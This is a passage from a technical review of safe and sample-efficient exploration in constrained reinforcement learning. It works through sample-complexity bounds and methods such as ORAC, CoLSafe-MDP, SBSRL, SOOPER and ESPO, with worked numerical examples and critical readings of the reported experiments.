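transitions from a generative model, and that in the worst case no algorithm can do better apart from logarithmic factors. Here ρ is a margin in probability. The algorithm's return is within ε of the best policy whose estimated chance of overspending, with costs rounded up, is at most δ − ρ. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives 32,000 transitions per state and action for the reward and 200,000 for safety. Halving ρ raises the second number to 800,000 and leaves the first unchanged.

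The two terms add, whereas ε² and ζ² multiply in the strict bound for expected cost. This does not mean that chance constraints are easier, because Lu and Yi compare their policy with one that already keeps a margin, while Liu and colleagues compare theirs with the best policy at the limit itself. Lu and Yi also warn that the margins in the two settings differ, so the safety terms are not directly comparable. Their result further assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may take a lot of computation.

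*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) finds a similar pattern for tasks that never end. With a generative model, learning takes about SA(B + L)/ε² transitions in the relaxed case and SA(B + L)/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. Here B is an upper bound on how long the process takes to settle, and L is an upper bound on how much the starting state can matter.

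### Why the bounds do not predict training times

The bounds describe how the number of samples grows in the hardest problem of a given size, but their constants can be enormous. For a grid of nine squares with 4 actions, 10 steps, one constraint, ε = 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' exact formula for the generative model gives about 26 billion transitions, which is more than anyone needs to learn a grid that small.

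They also allow for highly variable costs, but a rare failure has little variance. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 0.0002 takes about 25,000 episodes, as calculated earlier. For ε = 0.0002, the factor 1/ε² alone would be 25 million.

A robot with six sensors, each divided into ten levels, has a million states, and with continuous readings S is infinite. A neural network can still learn quickly if similar states need similar actions, but the formulas don't measure similarity. Liu and colleagues leave such function approximation to future work. A network can also fail for reasons that the bounds exclude. Further training may erase what it learned earlier, or its gradient may be zero, as it was for the standard CVaR update in the maze.

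The computation needed before each episode can also be large. In the relaxed case, Liu and colleagues' analysis requires a number of planning rounds that grows as H⁴/ε⁴, which is 160,000 in the example above. The main lessons that carry over to neural networks are to explore where estimates are uncertain and to expect exact compliance to take more episodes when the safety margin is narrow.

### Optimism about the worst outcomes

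An agent that maximises CVaR can be optimistic too, but it needs an upper limit for the mean of its worst returns. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, obtain one from the whole distribution of returns. For each state and action, let F(x) be the estimated probability that the return is at most x. They replace it with

max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

for every x below the largest possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant. This takes a share c/√n of the probability away from the lowest returns and gives it to the highest possible return. The step has a statistical basis, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an estimated distribution can be from the true one.

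For example, suppose an action has returned 0 in 5 of 25 trials (20%) and 10 in the rest, and the largest possible return is 20. With c = 0.5, the shift is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so the agent acts as if the action returned 0 in 10% of cases, 10 in 80% and 20 in 10%. This raises the action's CVaR at level 0.25 from 2 to 6. After 2,500 trials with the same proportions, the shift is 0.01 and the optimistic CVaR is 2.4.

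After a shift of k, the CVaR estimate at level α averages the quantiles between k and α + k instead of those between 0 and α. As long as k is larger than α, the estimate leaves out the worst fraction α of outcomes. A designer who cares more about rare outcomes chooses a smaller α, which makes this phase of exploration longer. With c = 0.5, it lasts for 4 trials at α = 0.25, 100 trials at α = 0.05 and 2,500 trials at α = 0.01.

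Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a large enough c, the shifted estimates are optimistic at every risk level when the agent evaluates a fixed policy in a tabular problem. They give no bound on the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy. As in other distributional methods, their agent takes the action with the best CVaR in each state, which may not give the best CVaR for the whole episode.

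In problems with continuous states, an agent almost never visits the same state twice, so exact counts are useless. Keramati and colleagues instead train a second network to predict which states and actions occur. If one more example of a state and action would barely change the network's prediction, the agent gives that pair a high count.

### Three tests of the optimistic CVaR agent

In the first test, a machine passes through 25 states. At each one, the agent can replace it, which ends the episode, or keep it running. Replacement gets cheaper with each state. Keeping the machine running at the last state has the lowest average cost, but that cost varies widely. The best policy for CVaR at level 0.25 waits until the last state and then replaces the machine. An agent that chose at random would reach that state about once in 17 million episodes. An optimistic agent treats untried actions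 as excellent, so it kept moving through the states and quickly reached the best CVaR. Keramati and colleagues found similar gains at levels 0.1 and 0.5.

In the second test, agents chose one of four drug combinations for a simulated HIV patient every 20 days. The optimistic agent again reached a better CVaR sooner than two epsilon-greedy agents, one using the same network and the other a different distributional method.

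The third test, on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, is the most informative for safety. The agent chose insulin doses around meals, and Keramati and colleagues counted the training episodes in which blood sugar became dangerously high or low. They tuned both methods on one patient and tested them on three others.

| Patient | Severe episodes during training, epsilon-greedy | Severe episodes during training, optimistic |
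|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Keramati and colleagues attribute the difference to faster learning, but the random doses probably also contributed. Under its best-performing schedule, the epsilon-greedy agent still made a third of its choices at random after 500 episodes, and a random insulin dose is dangerous in itself. Counting severe episodes in a version that stopped random dosing earlier would help separate the two causes. In either case, optimism reduced harm here without any rule for preventing harm.

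### Optimistic about ignorance, cautious about chance

A cautious agent can get stuck when it overestimates the cost of a path, because it stays away and never collects the data that would show the path to be safe. Underestimates are corrected when the agent takes the path and observes the actual cost. Optimism about cost avoids overestimates, but it causes constraint violations when the agent tries paths whose cost it has underestimated.

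McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to combine optimism and caution by treating two kinds of uncertainty differently. Their method, ORAC, maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost below a limit. It is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and cautious about the randomness that would remain.

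ORAC trains several networks to predict reward and cost, and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. The agent adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward. For cost, each network predicts the whole distribution. The agent subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from every quantile, then calculates the CVaR from the lowered quantiles. The resulting estimate is still based on the worst costs, but is optimistic about how high they might be.

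Before each step, the agent moves its intended action a limited distance in the direction that most improves

optimistic reward − λ′ · optimistic CVaR of cost.

The weight λ′ is the λ learned in training, plus the optimistic CVaR, minus the limit. For example, with λ = 3 and a limit of 5, a predicted CVaR of 4 gives λ′ = 2, while a predicted CVaR of 8 gives λ′ = 6. A prediction of 1 would make the weight negative, so the agent sets it to zero and explores for reward alone. The distance shrinks to zero during training.

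The learning update is the same as in an earlier method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), and McCarthy and colleagues gave both methods the same number of cost networks. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of exploration unusually well.

One test used a version of the Guarded Maze in which the guard affects a separate cost. The short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always has a cost of 4. With a limit of 5 on the CVaR at level 0.05, only the long path is acceptable. Each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps.

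| Guard's probability | Method | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps, failed runs counted as 500,000 | Average steps of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 6 | 308,000 | 180,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 10 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 3 | 425,000 | 250,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 8 | 263,000 | 204,000 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that ORAC explores more efficiently, but at a guard probability of 15% its entire advantage in average steps comes from the runs in which WCSAC failed. When WCSAC succeeded, it was faster on average, though those runs may have been the lucky ones. ORAC's clearer benefit is that it succeeds more reliably. McCarthy and colleagues also had to add a small reward in one corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long path, so optimism alone was not enough.

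The results on larger problems are less clear. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a simulated robot moves to a goal or a button while avoiding obstacles, with a cost limit of 10. In CityLearn, the agent heats and cools a building during random power cuts, with a cost limit of 720.

| Task and risk level | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR of cost, WCSAC | CVaR of cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
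| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On PointButton1 at the 50% level, ORAC met the limit on average and WCSAC did not, but the CVaR varied by about 3 points from run to run. The gain in reward on CityLearn is more convincing, and both methods stayed within the limit there.

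ORAC is also sensitive to its optimism settings. On PointButton1, the CVaR of the cost was 9.6 with the chosen settings. It rose to 14.3 when McCarthy and colleagues halved the optimism about cost, and to 13.5 when they increased the optimism about reward by a quarter. Both results are worse than WCSAC's, although these variants had only four runs each. An engineer who had to search for good settings would need several full training runs, which could easily cancel any saving in episodes.

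None of these figures measures how much harm the exploration caused, because McCarthy and colleagues measured costs in separate evaluation runs, without the shift towards uncertain actions. ORAC could have collided more often than WCSAC while learning and still produced a safer final policy. McCarthy and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safe exploration, and suggest an agent that switches between optimism and caution depending on whether it is meeting its constraint.

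## Exploring while staying safe in every episode

An agent that must be safe during learning, not just at convergence, has to identify dangerous policies from data it collected safely, without trying them. This limits which policies it can run in each episode.

### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) points out that a learner without prior information will inevitably take some actions that break the constraint. For example, two warehouses may look the same from the loading bay, but a left turn leads into an open lift shaft in one and a right turn does in the other. If a robot has to turn and knows nothing else, any rule it follows fails in at least one of them. Extra computation doesn't help, because the robot has no data to compute with. Methods that guarantee safety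 therefore start from a known set of safe states, a tested policy, or a rough model with a limit on its error.

Most of them then follow some version of the same loop:

1. Start with a policy that is known to be safe.
2. Use the data collected so far to determine which environments are still plausible.
3. Find the policies that meet the limit in every plausible environment.
4. Run one of these policies for an episode, choosing one that will provide useful data.
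5. Add the new data, which rules out some environments and so certifies more policies, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the opposite of optimism about cost, because the agent avoids an action as long as its cost might be too high.

### Growing a set of safe states

An early version of the loop certifies states instead of policies. Suppose the warehouse robot has a map and can predict where each move leads, but has to measure the floor's grip. It must never enter a square with grip below 0.3, and grip is known to change by at most 0.1 per metre. If measurements show that the grip at one square is at least 0.5, every square within (0.5 − 0.3)/0.1 = 2 metres is safe, including squares the robot has never visited.

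SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) used this idea to test machine settings safely. It modelled the unknown safety function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point, with error bars that are narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. SafeOpt can test any setting it has certified as safe, but a robot has to travel to a square before it can measure anything there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the method to such problems in 2016. The agent must also be able to reach a new state through safe states and return from it, as Murali, Deka and Baumann explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026). A square with good grip at the bottom of a slippery ramp fails this test if the robot can't climb out again.

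Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states it can certify as safe from the data, and the optimistic set contains those that could still turn out to be safe. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set. It looks there for states from which one move would lead to a state that is only in the optimistic set, and goes to the one with the widest error bar. Once all the error bars in the pessimistic set are narrow enough, it stops exploring and maximises reward within that set.

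This search can stall before it reaches the best policy. If a wet strip with a grip of 0.2 crosses the whole floor, the robot can never reach the dry area behind it. The robot may also stop at a safe strip. Suppose the squares are 1 metre apart and the strip has a grip of 0.38. Even a perfect measurement there shows only that the next square has a grip of at least 0.28, so the robot doesn't enter it, however many episodes it runs. Assuming that grip can change twice as fast would halve the distance each measurement certifies. Assuming too low a rate would allow faster progress but invalidate the guarantee.

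The main aim of CoLSafe-MDP is to save computation. The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long. Murali and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ of each state. Running totals keep the time per new measurement constant. The error bar is

Lλ + (a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate),

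where L is the largest rate at which safety can change. With L = 0.1 per metre and a radius of 1 metre, the first part is always 0.1. If each measurement has a noise level of 0.1 and the floor has 400 squares, 100 equally weighted measurements reduce the noise term to about 0.05 (for δ = 0.05, the allowed probability of any violation). A smaller radius would reduce the first part, but fewer measurements would then count towards each estimate. The method can therefore need more measurements in exchange for faster updates.

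On artificial grids and Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the running time and without a safety violation. This shows that it expands the safe set well, but doesn't measure how many episodes it saves. Its guarantee is unusually strict because, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state. However, the guarantee assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads.

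### From safe states to safe policies

When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead, it has to certify whole policies. DOPE (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2022), short for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration, does this in tabular problems. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) reports that DOPE combines optimism and pessimism to guarantee both safety during learning and a near-optimal result. Pessimism about cost restricts which policies the agent can run, while optimism favours those that might earn high returns or provide useful data.

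ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to continuous states. It first explores without regard to reward, always within the set of certified policies, and then uses what it learned to maximise reward. The first phase is there because an agent that only looks for high returns among the certified policies may never collect the data that would certify a better one. Wendl and colleagues object that this phase uses episodes on behaviour unrelated to the task, and that returns can be arbitrarily poor during it.

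Certifying a policy also requires searching for the plausible environment where its cost is highest. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this search is generally intractable. Earlier methods approximated it with heuristics that their safety proofs did not cover.

### Checking each policy in sampled environments

Their algorithm, SBSRL, replaces this search with a finite list of sampled environments. It assumes that the next state is f(x, a) plus normally distributed noise, where x is the current state, a is the action and f is an unknown function. The agent starts with a rough model of f, which could come from a simulator or recorded data, and a known bound B on the size and irregularity of the model's error. At least one policy must keep its expected cost at or below d − Δ in every environment that B allows, where d is the cost limit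 and Δ is a positive margin.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw M random functions from a Gaussian process centred on the rough model. Each function is a possible version of f.
2. Before each episode, clip every function so that it stays within the error bars that the data support.
3. Among the policies whose expected cost is safely below d in all M sampled environments, consider those that are expected to pass through enough uncertain states and actions. Choose the one with the highest return under the current best estimate of f.
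4. Run this policy for one episode and update the Gaussian process.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no policy meets both requirements. Then drop the exploration requirement and return the best remaining policy.

The safety argument needs only one of the M functions to be close to the true f everywhere. Let η be the required closeness. (The paper calls this ζ, which stands for the safety margin elsewhere in this text.) If f has n outputs, one for each state variable, a single random function is within η of the truth with probability at least

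p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)),

where exp(−φ) is the probability that one output of a function drawn from a zero-centred version of the process stays within η of zero everywhere. The chance that all M functions miss is at most (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, the designer needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

This is the same calculation as the one for the number of episodes needed to see one rare failure. The table uses δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 1.

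| State variables | Guaranteed chance that one sample is close | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1,208 |
| 6 | 0.012% | 24,274 |

These samples require computation but no extra episodes, because the agent tests each candidate policy in all M sampled environments and runs only the chosen policy in the real one.

The value φ = 1 is convenient for an example but probably too low. A small error in the model can build up over an episode, so the algorithm lowers the cost limit by

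η√n T²C/σ,

where T is the number of steps, C is the largest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This reduction has to be less than Δ. With four state variables, 100 steps, costs of up to 1 per step, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 10, a sampled function must be within 0.00005 of the truth everywhere. Random functions are rarely that close, so φ would usually be much larger than 1, and M would grow exponentially with it.

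### Exploration as a requirement

Many methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward, and the designer has to choose its size. SBSRL instead requires each policy to accumulate a minimum amount of epistemic uncertainty along its expected path. The agent gives up reward for information only when the policy with the highest estimated return falls short of this minimum.

The threshold also determines when to stop. Let G be the largest possible reward or cost per step, and let β be the width of the error bars in standard deviations. Vignola and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the real environment differs from its return in the estimated one by at most

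(GTβ/σ) × (the policy's accumulated uncertainty).

The threshold is εσ/(2GTβ), so this difference is less than ε/2 for every policy below it. When no certified policy reaches the threshold, the agent can estimate the return of every certified policy to within ε/2. The policy with the highest estimate then has a return within ε of the best certified policy's, because each of the two estimates can be wrong by at most ε/2.

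With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that the agent runs meets the cost limit, and exploration ends after at most about

CₚΓ³/ε²

episodes. Here Γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much the observations can reveal about f, and Cₚ is a constant for the problem. Γ increases with the number of episodes, but only slowly if f is smooth. The number of samples M doesn't appear in the bound. The length of an episode matters a great deal, however, because the proof gives a constant that grows as T⁶ when Γ stays the same. Doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64.

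Even with this guarantee, the agent can stop improving before it finds the best safe policy. The guarantee compares the final policy only with those the agent can reach by changing its starting policy continuously, through policies that all stay comfortably below the cost limit. Suppose the robot knows how to pass a shelf on the left, but passing on the right would be faster. The policies in between drive into the shelf, so the robot may never learn to pass on the right, even though that route is safe. The result would still be near-optimal under the theorem. Accepting a larger η reduces the number of samples needed, but it also weakens the guarantee, because the limit must be lowered further and the final policy then only has to match policies that stay further below d.

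The safety guarantee concerns expected cost, so it could still allow the warehouse robot's fast policy, which on rare occasions hits a worker.

### Simulations and a race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The first task limited the pendulum's accumulated angular speed, and the second limited the cart's accumulated distance from the centre. SBSRL stayed within these limits in every training episode and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked the limit only in the average model violated it in both tasks. The two versions differ only in this check, so the comparison is good evidence that testing policies in several environments prevents violations.

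On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which explored without regard to reward for the first three or five episodes. This supports making exploration a requirement instead of a separate phase, although the evidence comes from one small task repeated five times. Vignola and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment because the theoretical value is hard to estimate.

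The tests used 30 sampled environments. With four state variables and the values in the table, the formula guarantees only a 7% chance that 30 samples include a close one. The proof also doesn't cover the main experiments, which drew a new random outcome at every step instead of keeping M fixed functions. The absence of violations therefore suggests that these tasks need far fewer samples than the theory requires, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

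For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks trained to predict the next state, and required the policy to be safe under each network's predictions. They describe this version as a heuristic without a guarantee. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 steps per second, that had to reach a goal behind tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact.

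The car started with a model trained on 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving with a safe but slow policy. In each of three runs with different random seeds, it drove 75 more episodes, earning more reward than the slow policy while staying within the limit. A version that used the average of the five networks had higher costs. A test of this size can show whether average costs are acceptable, but it is too small to measure the risk of rare accidents. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes would complete all 225 without a crash about 80% of the time.

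In simulated benchmarks, the agents stayed within the limit throughout online training, but they began with recorded data from a policy that might have been unsafe.

### Switching to a safe policy in time

An agent can also begin an episode with an uncertain policy and abandon it before the cost gets too high. Wendl and colleagues do this in SOOPER, which relies on a known safe policy, for example one trained in a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds up

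- the cost so far in the episode, and
- a cautious estimate of the future cost if it takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy.

If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, without discounting, and the robot has already incurred a cost of 7. Taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy could add as much as 4, for a total of 11, while following the safe policy immediately would add at most 2. The safe policy therefore takes over, and the expected total stays at or below 9. At first, the safe policy takes over early because the estimate includes a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the agent can follow its own policy for longer.

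The agent trains its policy in a learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the return that the safe policy would earn from that point, so it has a reason to avoid the takeover if it can do better by itself. A bonus for uncertainty leads it to collect data that improve the policy and enlarge the set of actions it can take.

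Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER meets the expected-cost limit in every episode with high probability. The total return it loses over N episodes grows at most as Γ^(7/2)√N. The average loss per episode therefore falls to ε after about Γ⁷/ε² episodes, compared with Γ³/ε² for SBSRL. These bounds cannot be used to rank the methods, because SOOPER's guarantee covers the returns earned during training, SBSRL's covers only the final policy, and the two proofs use different kinds of episode.

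SOOPER's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy overall, not just with those it can reach through small safe changes. The switching rule helps make this possible because the robot can explore a new route past the shelf without first certifying a policy from start to finish. At each point, it only needs to be able to switch to the safe policy and stay within the cost limit. But the guarantee also requires that, from every state, the safe policy incurs no more cost than the optimal policy would. A policy that is safe when starting from the loading bay but can't avoid costs in a crowded aisle does not meet this condition.

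In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the safe policy under slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER continue under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. On a real race car, starting with a safe policy from a simulator, it roughly doubled the reward over five repetitions, again without exceeding the limit. In another test, the safe policy came from 2 million recorded transitions, which should count toward the data the method needs. Vignola and colleagues later reported higher rewards for SBSRL than for SOOPER in simulated benchmarks where both started from the same recorded data.

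### What safety during learning costs in episodes

Theoretical results appear to disagree about the price of staying safe. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, find a high price for a policy gradient method without a model. Their agent maximises

expected return + w · log(d − expected cost),

where w is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so it acts as a barrier. Its gradient puts a price of w divided by the remaining margin on each unit of cost. With w = 0.1, the price is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. If the agent starts with a safe policy and takes small enough steps, it stays on the safe side with high probability.

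This method needs about ε⁻⁶ samples to come within ε of the best return, apart from a further error if the network can't represent the best policy. The comparison method needs ε⁻⁴, which is 100 times fewer at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 times fewer at ε = 0.01. It guarantees zero violation only on average over training, so safe updates can offset unsafe ones.

The need to measure small margins helps explain the higher number. If the best policy lies at the limit, the agent has to approach the limit to earn a near-optimal return and must know the remaining margin accurately to choose a safe step. With a discount factor of 0.9, Ni and Kamgarpour's error bound requires about 3,000 episodes to estimate a margin of 1 to within half its size with 95% probability, and about 300,000 for a margin of 0.1. The agent also estimates each gradient from new episodes of the current policy, so it can't use its earlier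 data to certify the next policy.

Both rates are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so neither proves that safety must require this many samples. Another method in Ni and Kamgarpour's comparison has a rate of ε⁻¹⁴, even though it guarantees safety only for the final policy and has access to a generative model. Differences between these exponents can come from the proof as much as from the safety requirement.

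Huang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for reward-free exploration, in which the agent first learns the environment without a reward and must later find a good policy for any reward it receives. Their method, SWEET, starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below the limit, and runs it until the model predicts its cost accurately. It then repeatedly chooses the certified policy for which the model's predictions are most uncertain, and stops when even this uncertainty is small.

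In a tabular problem with S states, A actions, H steps and total rewards and costs between 0 and 1, SWEET needs about

(HS²A/ζ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes if only exploration has a cost limit. Without a limit, the best known rate is HS²A/ε². Both grow as 1/ε² when ε becomes small, which is why the title promises "nearly no additional" samples. The comparison treats ζ and κ as constants, but they can matter more than ε. The table shows the ratio of the two formulas at ε = 0.05, ignoring the constants and logarithms that both leave out.

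| Safety margin ζ | Baseline's margin κ | Ratio to exploration without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,010,000 |

Staying safe in every episode requires few extra samples only if the safety limit is loose and the baseline policy stays well below it. Reward-free exploration also needs many samples even without the safety requirement, because the agent has to learn enough to evaluate every policy.

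An expected-cost limit also makes exploration easier because the agent can mix policies. The robot scrapes a shelf in 16% of its trips through aisle A and never in aisle B, and its limit is 0.1 scrapes per episode. If it knows that B is safe but has no data on A, it can still choose A at random in 10% of episodes, because it would meet the limit even if every trip through A caused a scrape. As it learns more about A, it can go there more often. The table uses the same 95% limits as before and takes the observed rate to be equal to the true one.

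| Trips through A | Upper limit on scrape rate | Share of episodes that can use A | Average episodes needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 17% | 82 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 34% | 413 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 49% | 2,442 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 58% | 18,702 |

A robot that knew the true rate would use A in 62.5% of episodes and make 10,000 trips in 16,000 episodes. The cautious robot needs five times as many episodes to make its first 10 trips, but only 17% more to make 10,000. If the limit were 0.001, the cautious robot would need 1,000 episodes on average to make its first trip.

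Huang and colleagues' proof relies on the same kind of mixture. Some policies may be too risky to run alone, but the agent can learn about them by mixing them with the baseline. Mixing also avoids the stalling at the shelf, because the robot can pass on the right in a small share of episodes without trying the policies in between. Mixing works only because the limit applies to an average. CoLSafe-MDP allows no unsafe steps, so under its rule the robot can't take a dangerous route even once.

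Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) reach a much more pessimistic result with SaVeR, a method for estimating the return of a given policy from safely collected data. They describe problems in which no safe method can collect the data efficiently, even if it already knows the environment's parameters. Suppose, for example, that an estimate requires 1,000 trips through an aisle where every trip has a cost of 1, and the limit allows an average cost of 0.001 per episode. Those trips then take a million episodes, whatever the robot knows in advance. The bound for SWEET also becomes very large when ζ and κ are this small.

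The experiments suggest that an agent with good prior knowledge can be cautious without losing much reward. In simulated benchmarks, Vignola and colleagues found that SBSRL earned about as much reward as the version that checked only the average prediction, but only SBSRL met the limit in all 25 runs. Both versions had already trained on recorded data, so the comparison measures how much reward caution loses once the agent has a useful model. An agent with only a narrow safe policy and no such data would need many more episodes before it could try anything new.

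## How much data each update uses, and which data is replayed

An agent can also save data without changing its training conditions or exploration rule, either by varying how many steps it collects before each update or by learning from some stored transitions more often than from others. These approaches require neither a safe starting policy nor control over the environment, but they don't prevent harm in the episodes the agent runs.

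### Measuring the conflict between reward and safety

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi et al., 2024) presents ESPO (Efficient Safe Policy Optimization), an algorithm that collects more data for the next update when reward and safety conflict, and less otherwise. To detect conflict, ESPO estimates the reward gradient, which is the direction of policy change that raises expected return fastest, and the cost gradient, which is the direction that lowers expected cost fastest. The two conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step along either one then makes the other objective worse.

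The angle matters only when the policy's cost is close to the limit d. ESPO takes its update rule from an earlier method, PCRPO, which sets a band around the limit, from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, where h⁻ is zero or negative and h⁺ is zero or positive. The rule has three modes, and the middle one has two cases:

| Estimated cost | Direction of the update | Next batch |
|---|---|---|
| Above the band | g_c only | Smaller |
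| In the band, angle at most 90° | Weighted average of g_r and g_c | Smaller |
| In the band, angle above 90° | Weighted average of the two projected gradients | Larger |
| Below the band | g_r only | Smaller |

The projected reward gradient is

g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c,

which removes the part of g_r that would raise the cost. The projected cost gradient is the same formula with the two gradients swapped. If X is the default number of steps, the next batch has

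- X(1 + u) steps after a conflict, and
- X(1 − v) steps otherwise,

where the designer chooses the fractions u and v before training.

Suppose g_r = (3, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3 and the angle between them is 135 degrees, so they conflict. Their plain average, (1, 0.5), has a dot product of −0.5 with g_c, so following it would raise the cost. The projected gradients are (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.75, 1.25). Its dot products with g_r and g_c are 2.25 and 0.5, both positive, so a small enough step along it improves both return and cost. With X = 16,000 and u = 0.1, the next batch has 17,600 steps.

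If g_c is (1, 1) instead, the angle is 45 degrees, and the plain average, (2, 0.5), already improves both objectives. With v = 0.3, the next batch has 11,200 steps.

The first example also shows why an update might need more data when the gradients conflict. The direction (0.75, 1.25) equals 0.67 g_r + 1.25 g_c, so the weights on the two estimates add up to 1.92, compared with 1 in the aligned case. Estimation errors therefore affect the update more when the gradients conflict. Gu and colleagues use this to prove that moving samples from aligned updates to conflicting ones can reach the same accuracy with fewer samples in total. The proof assumes that the error falls linearly as the batch grows, and it doesn't show that any particular choice of u and v achieves the saving.

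The rule is less convincing when a policy is far over its cost limit. ESPO then follows only the cost gradient, so there is no conflict between gradients and it collects a smaller batch. The smaller batch makes the estimate of the cost gradient noisier, which is a problem when the cost still has to fall a long way.

Rare failures cause a similar problem. In the Safety-MuJoCo tests (simulated robots with limits on speed and other measures of safety), an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a batch of 16,000 steps can contain as few as 16 episodes. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, about 98% of 16-episode batches contain no failure. The estimated cost is then zero, so ESPO would normally follow the reward gradient and collect even less data next time. The published tests don't show how often this would happen, because costs in those tests are more frequent. In the OmniSafe tasks, for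 example, a robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it exceeds a speed limit.

### What the 25–29% saving measures

Gu and colleagues tested ESPO on three Safety-MuJoCo tasks and two from OmniSafe, another collection of simulated tasks. They report that ESPO needed 25–29% fewer samples than the baselines. The table gives the totals in millions of steps, and its last two columns are calculated from the published settings.

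| Task | Baselines | ESPO | Saving | Largest saving the settings allow | Updates after a conflict, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 8 | 5.7 | 28.8% | 30% | about 15 |
| Walker | 8 | 6.2 | 22.5% | 50% | about 275 |
| HumanoidStandup | 8 | 5.1 | 36.3% | 50% | about 140 |
| Hopper | 10 | 7.3 | 27.0% | 40% | about 130 |
| Ant | 10 | 7.6 | 24.0% | 40% | about 160 |

The saving ranges from 22.5% to 36.3% across tasks. The narrower range in the abstract fits the averages of 29.2% and 25.5% for the two collections.

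The baselines' totals are budgets that the experimenters set in advance. Every baseline made 500 updates, with 16,000 steps each in Safety-MuJoCo and 20,000 in OmniSafe. ESPO also made 500 updates but used smaller batches for most of them. Its saving therefore can't exceed v, the fraction by which the designer chose to shrink the batch. On Reacher, v was 0.3 and ESPO saved almost the full 30%, which suggests that it rarely found a conflict. (The estimates in the last column assume that u and v stayed constant, although the algorithm also allows them to shrink during training.)

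So the totals don't show how many steps each method needs to reach the same return within the same cost limit. If a baseline had plateaued on Reacher after 5 million steps, it would have needed fewer steps than ESPO's 5.7 million, but the table would still list it at 8 million.

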